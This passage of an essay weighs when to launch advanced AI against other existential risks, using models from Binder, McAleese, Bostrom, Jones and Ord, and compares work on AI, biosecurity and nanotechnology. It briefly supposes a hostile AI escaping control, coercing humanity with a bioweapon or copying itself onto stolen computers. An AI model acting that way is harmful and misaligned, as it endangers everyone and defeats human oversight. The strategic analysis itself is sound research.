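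The table shows how much total existential risk depends on this, using the median dates of the three illustrative timelines. It assumes that an AI launched today would have a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, that other new technologies add 0.088% a year (from Ord's estimates), and that safe AI ends those other risks.

| AI's danger | Arrival in 2030 | Arrival in 2038 | Arrival in 2058 |
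|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5% of its level each year | 17% | 12% | 7% |
| Stays at 20% | 20% | 21% | 22% |
| Rises by 2% of its level each year | 22% | 26% | 39% |

If AI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived, a 28-year delay would add only about two percentage points to the total risk. The other risks alone are therefore a weak reason to hurry, and how AI's danger changes over time matters far more.

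The effect of a late arrival on risk also depends on why it is late. If AI arrives in 2058 because it was hard to invent, safety researchers may have spent most of the years before then guessing what it would look like. If developers could have launched it in 2035 but held back, researchers would have had more than twenty years to study something close to the real system.

### Binder's rule for when to launch

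Binder's 2021 model gives the AI launch date that minimises existential risk. Let *p* be the existential risk from launching AI and *r* the yearly rate of other existential risk, as in the previous section. Humanity must survive the wait and then launch AI safely. Each year of waiting reduces the chance of surviving until launch by a proportion *r*, but raises the chance of a safe launch, 1 − *p*. Waiting lowers total risk as long as the yearly proportional growth in 1 − *p* is greater than *r*.

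Suppose a year of research would cut the risk from machine intelligence from 20% to 18%. The chance of a safe launch would rise from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. Waiting that year is worthwhile unless the other existential risks exceed 2.5% a year, far more than Ord or the tournament forecasters believed.

Binder then assumes that the danger falls at a constant proportional rate *g*. The yearly gain from waiting is *gp*/(1 − *p*), and this equals *r* when

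*p* = *r*/(*r* + *g*)

Humanity should launch when the danger has fallen to this level. Here are some results for a danger that starts at 20%:

| Other risk per year (*r*) | Yearly fall in AI's danger (*g*) | Launch when the danger reaches | Wait | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% | 9 years | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 72 years | 11% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 8 years | 16% |
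| 1% | 2% | 33% | None | 20% |

It is best to wait a long time before launching machine intelligence when other risks are low and safety research makes slow but real progress. Fast progress shortens the best wait because the research is finished sooner. In the last row, other risks grow faster than research can compensate for, so it is best to launch at once.

If some other risk of extinction always remains, waiting forever makes extinction certain, so humanity should eventually launch AI, however dangerous it still is. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble.

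The rule assumes that safe AI ends the other risks. If it leaves a fraction *k* of them, each year of waiting adds only (1 − *k*)*r* to total risk, and this replaces *r* in the formula. When *k* is 1, the other risks give no reason to hurry. Doubts about whether safe AI would remove these risks are therefore reasons to wait.

Binder also worried that some decision-makers would care mainly about their own survival. A government that feared nuclear attack might put its own yearly risk at 1%, and so be willing to launch a machine intelligence once the danger from it fell to 9%, even though humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 1%. Publishing a safety technique that cut the danger from 12% to 8% could cause that government to launch at once. This could increase total risk, but only if people would have used the time until the danger fell to 9% without the technique to do something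 better, such as agree on a treaty.

The rule would favour an earlier launch if other risks were much higher than Ord thinks. *Superintelligence 27* includes an argument from Kenzi Amodei that they are, based on the absence of visible alien civilisations among some 10²² stars. Something must stop nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If the obstacle comes after a civilisation reaches our stage, it is probably something that destroys civilisations. A hostile superintelligence is a poor candidate, since it would probably spread through space and be just as visible. On this argument, some other danger, perhaps an unknown one, is likely to destroy us before we build AI. But the obstacle may come earlier, for example if life hardly ever begins. One reader also replied that the known dangers don't seem nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation.

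### What McAleese's figures imply

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thought the risk might have been 90% or more if nobody had worked on alignment, while Ord's 10% estimate assumed a serious effort, so he chose a figure in between. He also guessed that each year of research would reduce the risk by one percentage point, which means alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

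McAleese compared this gain with the risk of waiting. Ord puts the risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each per century, and natural risks are lower. Together these state risks come to about 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the gain from a year of research. McAleese thought humanity could wait a thousand years if these were the only other risks.

McAleese was much less sure about delay once he included engineered pandemics and other new technologies, because Ord's estimates for these total about 8% over the century, close to the 10% for AI. But comparing totals is misleading, because the effect of delay depends on how much each risk changes per year. On McAleese's figures, a year of delay lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point and raises the risk from the other technologies by about 0.09 points, so the reduction is about eleven times the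 increase. Waiting 50 years would reduce total risk from 50% to about 4.5%.

The weakest assumption is that the danger falls by a steady one percentage point a year, because getting from 2% to 1% is probably much harder than getting from 50% to 49%. If the danger instead fell by 2% of its level each year, the first year's gain would be the same, but later gains would shrink. Binder's rule would still support a long delay, of more than 120 years, but total risk would be higher, at about 14%.

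Very little research progress is needed to justify waiting. If the danger from AI is 50%, delay lowers total risk if research reduces that danger by more than one percentage point every 23 years. If the danger is 10%, research has to reduce it by one point about every 13 years. McAleese's figures therefore support delay even if he was far too optimistic about research. They would not support it if growing stocks of hardware or fiercer competition made AI more dangerous each year, because research would have to offset that increase as well.

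McAleese assumes that engineered pathogens are purely a transition risk. That is true of mirror life, but not of ordinary viruses, which someone could release in any year. If it were true of all engineered pathogens, delaying AI would add no pathogen risk in years without a dangerous biological invention and a great deal in a year that brought one.

This affects which years of delay add the most risk. Postponing AI from 2030 to 2034 would probably add almost no risk from mirror life, whereas postponing it from 2040 to 2050 might force humanity to face mirror life without a superintelligence to help. If that added an existential risk of 3% over the decade, or 0.3% a year, it would be more than three times the average yearly risk from waiting, but still less than a third of the one-percentage-point yearly reduction in risk that McAleese expects from alignment research.

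### Why Bostrom recommends speed

Bostrom's 2026 paper reaches a very different conclusion, mainly because it counts different losses. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure ageing and disease. Bostrom assumes people now alive have 40 years left on average. If medicine could permanently hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, people now alive would live another 1,400 years on average.

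If launching AI has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it gives people an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% is the highest risk at which launching immediately would be better, for people now alive, than never launching. It is not a recommendation to launch at that risk, because waiting for a safer launch could be better than either.

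When Bostrom adds the choice of launch date, his rule is almost the same as Binder's, except that it uses ordinary death, at 2.5% a year, in place of other existential risks. Suppose AI's danger starts at 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Bostrom's basic formula gives a wait of eight months, until the danger falls below about 19%. Binder's rule, applied to the same AI danger with other existential risks at 0.1% a year, gives a wait of about 30 years, until the danger is 1%.

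The table gives some results from a fuller version in Bostrom's appendix. That version assumes that people care somewhat less about the distant future, would find life after AI twice as good, and dislike risking the years they already expect to have.

| Yearly fall in AI's danger | Initial danger 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
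| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4 years | 32 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1 year | 8 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 99% | 5 months | 9 months | 11 months | 1 year |

Bostrom expects the rate of research progress to vary. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, so he expects moderate progress. Once developers have a system they could deploy, researchers can test it directly and use it in their work. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year. After that, he expects the rate to return to its earlier level for several years and finally become very slow.

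A month of waiting adds the most safety just after AGI becomes available. Bostrom finds that if people could also control how fast they reached that point, they should often hurry towards it and then pause for some months or a few years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under the best plan, developers would launch sooner if a system kept passing safety tests and wait longer if it kept failing them.

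He expects the months around AGI to be dangerous for other reasons, because specialised AI might spread the ability to make bioweapons or provoke a major war. This makes a long pause at that point harder to justify. A treatment for ageing developed without AGI would make a long pause easier to justify, because people who expected to live much longer anyway could wait decades for a safer launch.

None of this advice is meant to minimise existential risk, which Bostrom left for a possible later paper. His account of how safety research progresses would still help with that goal, but the advice would change. If other existential risks are 0.1% a year and AI's danger has fallen to 5%, waiting still lowers total risk under Binder's rule as long as research reduces AI's danger by more than about 2% of its current level each year. The pause should then continue well into the slow final period.

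Existential risk is also a weak reason to hurry towards AGI. Each year saved avoids only about 0.1% of other risk, so speed makes sense mainly if developers add the saved years to the later pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that they probably could not, because a race makes it very difficult to stop for long enough if the important safety problems take years or decades to solve. Companies need to move slowly to notice and solve problems, so those that race are likely to solve only the easiest ones. Bostrom himself estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. A company that reached AGI three years earlier and then paused for three months would have lost more time for safety work than it gained.

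### What a year's pause might achieve

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a pause near the end could help. It follows an example from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes 18 months to progress from automating programming to beating top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, there is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Progress accelerates so sharply that three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

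The AI Futures Project thinks that strict safety checks could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan models this as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. He also tests a stricter plan, in which a company spends the first year using all its computers for safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in the basic scenario.

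A year's delay would add about 0.1% of other existential risk, so a pause that achieved even a small part of this reduction in AI risk would be well worthwhile. But Gan's figures illustrate one set of assumptions and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan could keep the monthly danger under his chosen limit without delaying AI by more than a year, which is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up. The stricter plan also leaves the company no resources to serve customers for two and a half years, so the company would be very unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

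### Objections to counting only people now alive

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed by Bostrom's paper, partly because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people care about future generations. He thinks most people care about much more than the length and quality of their own lives. He expects that most would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble.

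In the discussion beneath Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit made a similar point about the comparison with surgery, saying that the analysis leaves the patient's wishes out of the decision. Bostrom replied that a patient can have the final word and still benefit from someone working out the risks. He accepted that people care about their children, which favours a later date, but pointed out that they also care about their parents, which favours an earlier one. He said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but that it could be one voice among several in a "moral parliament".

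Oliver Habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a small chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Bostrom answered that working out what follows from various moral positions can be useful. He also thinks that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That seems true of most spending decisions, but a government that cares less about future people may still care a great deal about whether any will exist.

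Häggström calls Bostrom's statement that he is examining only one perspective "a kind of deniability clause". He fears that policymakers will remember the conclusion and forget the condition. His worry is reasonable because some of the paper's most memorable sentences, including the comparison with surgery, do not repeat the condition. But it isn't an objection to the calculation, since people who care only about those now alive do have much more reason to hurry.

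A more serious problem for comparing existential risks is that the calculation treats a 97% chance of everyone dying as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom accepts this in a footnote. The expected number of deaths is the same, but only extinction prevents every future life, the difference Parfit considered so important.

Giving future generations even a little weight pushes the best launch date much later. In the earlier example, where AI's danger starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is after eight months, when the danger is about 19%. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait about eleven years, until the danger was 6%.

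### Economic growth as a reason for speed

The economist Charles Jones asked in 2024 how much existential risk people should accept in return for economic growth. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, explains Jones's model for non-economists. In the model, people can switch on an AI that makes incomes grow unusually fast but could cause extinction in any year. They choose how long to run it before shutting it down for good.

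Suppose the AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction, and that people initially value a year of life at six times a year's income. Running the AI for another year then brings a gain worth 10% of a year's income, while the risk is equivalent to a loss of 1% of six years' income, or 6% of a year's income, so they should run it. As they get richer, extra income matters less to them compared with staying alive, so the risk becomes equivalent to losing a larger share of their income. If each 10% rise in income always adds the same amount to their well-being, they should stop after 40 years, when the cumulative chance of extinction will have reached 33%.

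The answer is very different if extra income loses its value faster. Under another common assumption in economics, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone with twice the income. People in Jones's model should then stop after about four and a half years, at a risk of 4%. Economists don't agree on which assumption is better. Bostrom notes that people in the model should accept far more risk if AI would also reduce death rates. Houlden's extensions mostly favour caution. AI is less valuable if incomes would grow without it, and a pause to make it safer can raise long-term welfare under some conditions.

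Faster growth by itself doesn't make extinction less likely, so Jones's trade-off gives no reason to expect an early arrival to lower existential risk. It mainly helps explain why people who agree about the danger can still want different dates. But Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies spend more on safety, in which case growth could shorten the dangerous period, even if it raised the risk for a while. This would favour an early arrival only if governments and companies spent enough of the new wealth on safety before the most dangerous systems arrived, and on the early timeline they would have only a few years to do so.

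### Changing the order without hurrying AI

A superintelligence might help prevent mirror life if it arrived first. Building AI sooner is one way to get that order, but it leaves less time for alignment. A ban on building mirror bacteria could achieve the same order without reducing that time. Such a ban is an example of differential technological development. McAleese recommends slowing several dangerous technologies together so that AI can come later without leaving humanity exposed to the others.

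Binder's rule shows how these efforts support each other. With AI's danger at 20% and falling by 10% a year, halving other existential risks from 0.1% to 0.05% a year lengthens the best wait from 30 years to 37. It also reduces the total risk from about 4% to a little over 2%. Vaccines and better DNA screening therefore also make it safer to take time over AI.

The main objection to slowing a technology is that it requires nearly everyone to cooperate. If twenty teams could build something dangerous and nineteen decide not to, the most optimistic team can still go ahead, and it has probably underestimated the danger. Slowing a technology is easiest when few groups can develop it and others can see what they are doing.

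It can also be hard to tell which work reduces risk. McAleese discusses the idea of well-funded laboratories buying large amounts of hardware early, so that they reach superintelligence before small, less careful groups can afford to try. But this would probably also bring superintelligence sooner. Restricting who can buy large numbers of chips would limit competition without that drawback.

He also considers using genetic engineering to produce more intelligent researchers. They would speed up AI as well as alignment, but might help alignment more, because developers can improve AI by trial and error while alignment may need to work the first time. On most forecasts, these researchers would arrive too late to matter much. A child born in 2030 would be eight at the median date of the middle timeline.

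### Ord's case for a moratorium

Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that he prefers this to a pause because development resumes automatically when a pause ends. Under a moratorium, society would first have to find a compelling case for lifting the ban. He thinks nobody has yet shown that superintelligence would be safe, or that anyone has the legitimate authority to create it.

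Ord questions the common objection that the United States and China would never agree. He thinks people who raise it assume that the danger will always seem as abstract as it does now. If AI improves gradually, both governments will see increasingly alarming systems before anyone builds a superintelligence. He also doubts that either country could safely race ahead and use superintelligence to disarm the other.

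*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states choosing whether to race or pause. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, pausing is the best choice for a purely self-interested state, whatever its rival does. At lower risk, both may prefer a joint pause to a race, but each fears that the other will secretly continue. The choice therefore depends heavily on how dangerous governments believe AI is. A leader who accepted the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI would have far less reason to pause than one who accepted Ord's 10%.

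Each side would also need to check that the other was keeping its promise. Ord suggests inspections, chips that report their location, and equal cuts in computing power. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union verified cuts in their bomber fleets by sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes could see them. Rivals could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in the same way. The precedent is encouraging, but a bomber is much easier to see from the air than a data centre's workload, and better algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed.

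Ord also thinks people underestimate moral change. Many intellectuals around 1900 expected that once scientists could alter the inherited traits of future generations, everyone would do it. Scientists can now do much of this, but hardly anyone does, largely because people came to think it was wrong. Superintelligence would be harder to stigmatise, because it could bring enormous wealth and military power, and companies have already invested heavily in building it.

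Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire. It might provoke a political backlash, or leave many companies just short of the forbidden level with a growing stock of chips, ready to race when the ban ended. He suggests also restricting the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. A long moratorium might also get easier to maintain as people came to see it as normal and investors lost interest.

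Bostrom lists other ways that a pause could do harm. A ban might come so early that it seemed pointless, which would make people less willing to stop later. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes with less public oversight. The powers needed to enforce a worldwide ban could lead towards tyranny. He is more supportive of a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, although it would probably last only months.

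He also fears that a temporary ban could become permanent. A permanent ban would affect existential risk as well as the people who missed the benefits. At Ord's rates, the other new technologies would have about a 4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over 50 years, but nearly a 60% chance over 1,000 years. Never reaching the most advanced technology possible would also count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even if nobody died early.

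Other technologies matter much less for a shorter moratorium. Over ten years, they would add a little under 1% of existential risk. If the risk from AI would otherwise be 20%, a ten-year moratorium lowers total risk as long as it brings the risk from AI below about 19.3%. Ten years of research could easily achieve that if the moratorium held. But if developers kept working in secret, or many more of them were ready to race when it ended, AI could easily be more dangerous after the moratorium than before it.

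## Which risk to work on first under short and long timelines

The best risk to work on depends on each risk's size, how far extra work would reduce it, how many people are already doing that work, and whether the work would be finished in time to help. A fairly small risk that few people have tried to reduce can be a better choice than a large one that already has thousands of researchers.

### What a 10% cut is worth

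The earlier example used Ord's 1 in 30 risk per century from engineered pathogens and a 10% risk from AI when it arrives. Suppose a project could permanently cut one of these risks by a tenth. The table shows how many percentage points of existential risk this would remove over the next 100 years.

| AI arrives in | Effect of safe AI on biological risk | 10% cut in biological risk | 10% cut in AI risk | How much easier biological work must be |
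|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Ends it | 0.03 points | 1 point | 29 times |
| 10 years | None | 0.3 points | 1 point | 3 times |
| 50 years | Ends it | 0.17 points | 1 point | 6 times |
| 50 years | None | 0.3 points | 1 point | 3 times |

"Easier" here means that the same money cuts the risk by a larger proportion. In the first row, a donor whose money could cut AI risk by 1% should prefer to work on biological risk only if the same money could cut it by more than 29%. In the second row, a cut of just over 3% would be enough.

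The first row also shows the most that biological work can achieve. The total risk from pathogens in those 10 years is 0.34%, so even perfect protection, starting today, would do only as much good as a 3.4% cut in AI risk. If safe AI has no effect on the risk from pathogens, perfect protection would do as much good as a 30% cut in AI risk.

### How many people already work on each risk

Bakerlee (2026), in *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, counts only about 160 people worldwide who work full-time on reducing existential risk from biology, and compares this with 200 or more organisations working on AI safety. Bakerlee works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

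These counts allow a rough comparison if each doubling of a field cuts risk by the same proportion, which means an extra person matters less in a larger field. On this assumption, with AI arriving in 10 years and safe AI ending biological risk, a new person would do more good in biology if AI safety already had more than about 4,700 people. If safe AI would leave biological risk unchanged, the threshold falls to about 520. Two hundred organisations would reach the higher figure with an average of 24 staff each, and the lower one with fewer than three. AI safety almost certainly has more than 520 people and may well have fewer than 4,700, so the choice could depend on how much safe AI would reduce biological risk.

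The comparison is crude. It leaves out the many people in public health and vaccine research whose work would also help against an engineered pathogen. It also assumes that 160 people would make equal progress on either problem.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, thinks they would make more progress on biology. He told Wiblin in August 2025 that he puts the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1–3%. He argued that biology could be the better choice even for someone who puts the risk from AI at 30%, because biological risk is more neglected and easier to reduce. But 30% is 10 to 30 times his estimate for biology, so his argument holds only if biological risk is much easier to reduce.

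Snyder-Beattie's main evidence is that physical defences are cheap. Walls and good filters block microbes, so these defences work without anyone predicting which pathogen an attacker will use. A reusable rubber respirator could cost about $10 and last 20 years in storage, which works out to 50 cents per person per year. Thirty million respirators, for people who would have to keep working outside their homes, would cost $300 million. One for every American would cost about $170 million a year over the storage life, a little under 2% of what he says the country spends on missile defence.

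AI safety has no product to buy that is as simple as respirators. However, respirators would only work if people received them in time and wore them correctly for months, which nobody has tried on a national scale. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND proposes nine measures and calls the risk from AI bioweapons potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists and technology companies develop suitable safeguards.

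### When work does the most good

The value of work on a risk also depends on when people do it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" for the problem that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety might later discover that another risk mattered more, that AI companies would have done the work anyway, or that new tools had made it easy. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

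Other kinds of work are more valuable early. Correcting a bad strategy does more good the sooner it happens, and people who train early have longer to use their skills. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for the missing years. Ord was least sure how much this need for sequence mattered.

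Ord relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and concluded that people should spend more of the following decade on strategy, training and recruitment and leave more of the direct research until later. That decade has now passed. On the middle timeline, the median date is only 12 years away, so direct research on AI is much less likely to be misdirected. On the late timeline, the median is still about 32 years away, so someone who believes that timeline is in roughly Ord's position and could reasonably follow his original advice. On the early timeline, with a median of 2030, a new recruit would barely have time to learn the subject.

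Nearsightedness is also a bigger problem for some risks than for others. Respirators would protect people against existing viruses and most airborne ones that anybody might design. It is much harder to prepare for a nanofactory when nobody knows how one would work.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive. If a catastrophe threatens in 2029, only people who start soon can help prevent it, whereas many more may be available to deal with one in 2060. This favours working on AI and ordinary engineered viruses over mirror life and nanotechnology, which are very unlikely to threaten anyone in the next few years.

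### Spreading work across possible dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) argues against planning for any single arrival date. He gives an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He points out that even Kokotajlo has a wide distribution, which implies a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. A plan made only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

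Ord recommends a portfolio, in which different people prepare for different dates. He told Wiblin to imagine a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. Each resident can specialise in one of these jobs, as long as the town does both.

Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time. The chance that a project finishing at the end of 2030 will be too late is 50% on the early timeline, 15% on the middle one and 5% on the late one.

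The book's example understates the loss for some kinds of protection. If AI is certain to arrive in 10 years and end biological risk, a five-year project to stockpile respirators will finish in time. But half of the dangerous period will have passed by then, so the project can provide only half the benefit it would if it were ready today.

A late arrival also changes which work is useful. Ord notes that by 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed public opinion. Advice written for today's companies and politicians could then be useless, while a research field or organisation founded now might have grown enormously. He thinks that most governments prepare too little for an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may be planning too heavily around one.

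### The case for concentrating on an early arrival

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts Ord's point about uncertainty, but thinks most people should still concentrate on the possibility that machine intelligence arrives early. He argues that few people would have worked on the problem by then, that the danger would be greater, and that useful plans are easier to make for a world that still resembles the present one. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five.

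Greenblatt also expects work aimed at an early arrival to keep more of its value if AI comes later than work aimed at a later arrival would keep if AI came early. The middle timeline gives a 15% chance of arrival by 2030. To match work that helps only if AI arrives later, work that helps only if it arrives by 2030 would have to be nearly six times as effective when it helps. If the early work kept half its value when AI came later, it would need to be only one and a half times as effective. Safety tests for current models might keep that much value, but a plan that depends on friendly relations with the managers of one company probably would not.

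Another reader of Ord's essay concluded instead that more people should be trying to delay AI, because the sooner it arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time. On this view, a short timeline favours work on AI risk, but not necessarily technical research.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether preparing for early arrival achieves more. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. More time allows money and staff to accumulate. If the effective altruism movement kept growing at its past rate of 10–25% a year, it would be about two to seven times as large by 2035. But governments and other donors would probably also spend more on AI safety by then, which would leave fewer good opportunities for any one donor.

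Preventing an AI takeover also does less good if the surviving world then fails in some other way. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated that a world without an AI takeover would have prospects about 30–50% better if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because the earlier transition would be more sudden, making it easier for a small group to seize power. By these estimates, takeover risk would have to fall by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 world to do as much good as a 1-point cut in the 2035 world, before considering how likely each date is. The researchers rated prospects for 2045 below those for 2035 because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. They say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

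Their practical advice is more convincing than these estimates. They suggest that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should focus on early arrival, while donors should focus on arrival closer to 2035. New projects take time to hire and train people, so it would be very hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. This division of work would also produce something like the portfolio Ord wants.

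### Biosecurity when AI may come soon

If safe AI would end the danger from pathogens, biosecurity is less valuable when AI arrives early. The risk from pathogens before AI is 0.37% on the early timeline and 1.3% on the late one, so cutting it by the same proportion prevents about three and a half times as much risk on the late timeline. Forethought's researchers also expected later dates to bring more danger from war and bioweapons. They estimated the damage from catastrophes other than takeovers at 1.5–3% of the future's expected value if automation comes in 2027, and 4.5–5% if it comes in 2045.

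Rethink Priorities' *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025) argues against the suggestion that the approach of AI makes all other work nearly useless. AI may be slow to solve problems that require new laws, factories or public consent, and several years of benefits are worth having in the meantime. A commenter objected that this misses the main argument for working on AI, which is that AI matters more even if other work keeps all its value. That seems right. The paper gives good reasons not to abandon biosecurity, but it doesn't show that an extra dollar would do more good on biosecurity than on AI.

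A better argument for biosecurity is that AI may increase the danger from pathogens before it removes it. Bakerlee expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Suppose AI makes the yearly risk from pathogens five times as high for the next 10 years. Experts forecast about that increase for epidemics if AI became as useful to an attacker as a skilled virologist. The risk over those 10 years would then be 1.7% instead of 0.34%, as much as in 50 years at the old rate. Biological work would have to be only six times easier than AI work, instead of 29 times. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because AI that helps beginners would increase ordinary epidemics more than extinction risk.

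AI also makes some safeguards more valuable. Rethink Priorities gives the example of making it harder to buy the ingredients of a biological weapon. This achieves little as long as most would-be attackers don't know how to make one. If AI supplied that knowledge, access to materials would become the main obstacle, and the same controls would prevent many more attacks.

Speed matters whether or not AI raises the danger. Snyder-Beattie's team hopes to put its main defences in place in about two and a half years. These include respirators, cleaner indoor air, early detection, and medicines. Suppose they halve the risk from pathogens once they are ready, and AI arrives 10 years from now. They would then remove the following amounts of existential risk over the century:

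- 0.13 percentage points if safe AI ends the danger from pathogens
- 0.6 points if safe AI ends it, but AI makes it five times as high until then
- 1.5 points if AI never affects it, and people keep renewing the defences

These are worth about the same as cutting AI risk by 1%, 6% and 15%. The programme would be an excellent investment in the third case, and probably a good one in the second if it cost only a few hundred million dollars. In the first case, the programme would be the better choice only if the same money would achieve very little in AI safety.

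The value of work on mirror life depends more on the timeline. Bakerlee says only about ten people work on mirror-life policy full-time, and he wants every country able to make mirror cells to have binding restrictions by the end of 2028. He also wants tested instructions for turning a bedroom into a clean room, since mirror bacteria might contaminate outdoor air for months. His colleagues' first attempts, with tape and towels, reduced the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold, but the target is a thousandfold. On the early timeline, AI would probably arrive before anyone could make a mirror bacterium, so these measures would matter mostly if AI sped up the research without controlling its results. On the late timeline, they could be among the most valuable biological projects.

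Even people who expect an early arrival have some reason to work on the restrictions now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that later AI systems could take over some preparations, but that changes to slow-moving institutions have to begin before progress speeds up. For example, an AI could help design a better air filter in 2032, but would be much less able to get dozens of parliaments to pass a law within a few months.

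Defences against pathogens could also reduce the risk from AI. In his interview with Snyder-Beattie, Wiblin mentioned that a hostile AI might threaten humanity with a biological weapon to get its way. Suppose the AI would use a pathogen in a fifth of AI catastrophes, and in half of those it could not succeed any other way. Perfect defences would then lower AI risk from 10% to 9%, a reduction about three times the whole risk from human-made pathogens in the 10 years before AI arrives. If AI comes soon, reducing AI risk could be most of the value of biosecurity.

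Both fractions are invented, though, and the second is probably too high for a superintelligence, which would have other weapons. The argument is stronger for an earlier, less capable AI with few other ways to cause harm. Rethink Priorities adds that the international cooperation needed for biosecurity could help in an AI crisis. Experience of sharing information and inspecting laboratories might well be useful, but equipment for detecting viruses would not help against an AI that had copied itself onto stolen computers.

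If machine intelligence arrives early, the most promising projects for reducing biological risk are cheap defences that could be ready within two or three years and would work against many pathogens, whoever released them. A later arrival leaves more time to train specialists, change building standards and negotiate treaties, and more years to benefit from the results.

### Nanotechnology

The case for working on nanotechnology now is much weaker. On the middle timeline, with slow progress in nanotechnology, its existential risk was estimated earlier at 0.2% if it came before AI. Cutting that risk by a tenth removes 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for the same cut in AI risk, so work on nanotechnology would have to be about 45 times easier than work on AI. On the late timeline, with fast progress, it would have to be only about five times easier, but that combination of assumptions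 is hard to believe.

Hardly anyone works on the problem. Snodin estimated that, among effective altruists, at most one person did so half-time. By the rule used above for biology, and with the middle-timeline figures, a new researcher would be about 20 times as valuable there as in AI safety if AI safety has 520 people, and about 200 times if it has 4,700. Even the lower figure is hard to believe. The rule doesn't account for why a field is empty, which may be because people have overlooked it or because nobody knows what useful work to do. Nearsightedness is a particularly serious problem here, since a defence designed today might be meant for a machine that nobody ever builds.

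It would still be worth paying a few people to follow progress towards molecular manufacturing and work out which early achievements would be warning signs. If the technology developed without advanced AI, there would probably be time to expand this work. If AI came first, it could do most of the technical research on defences, but governments might have very little time to agree on inspections. Some preparation for an inspection agreement could therefore be useful even on a short timeline. Much of it would overlap with the work needed to inspect biological laboratories and data centres.
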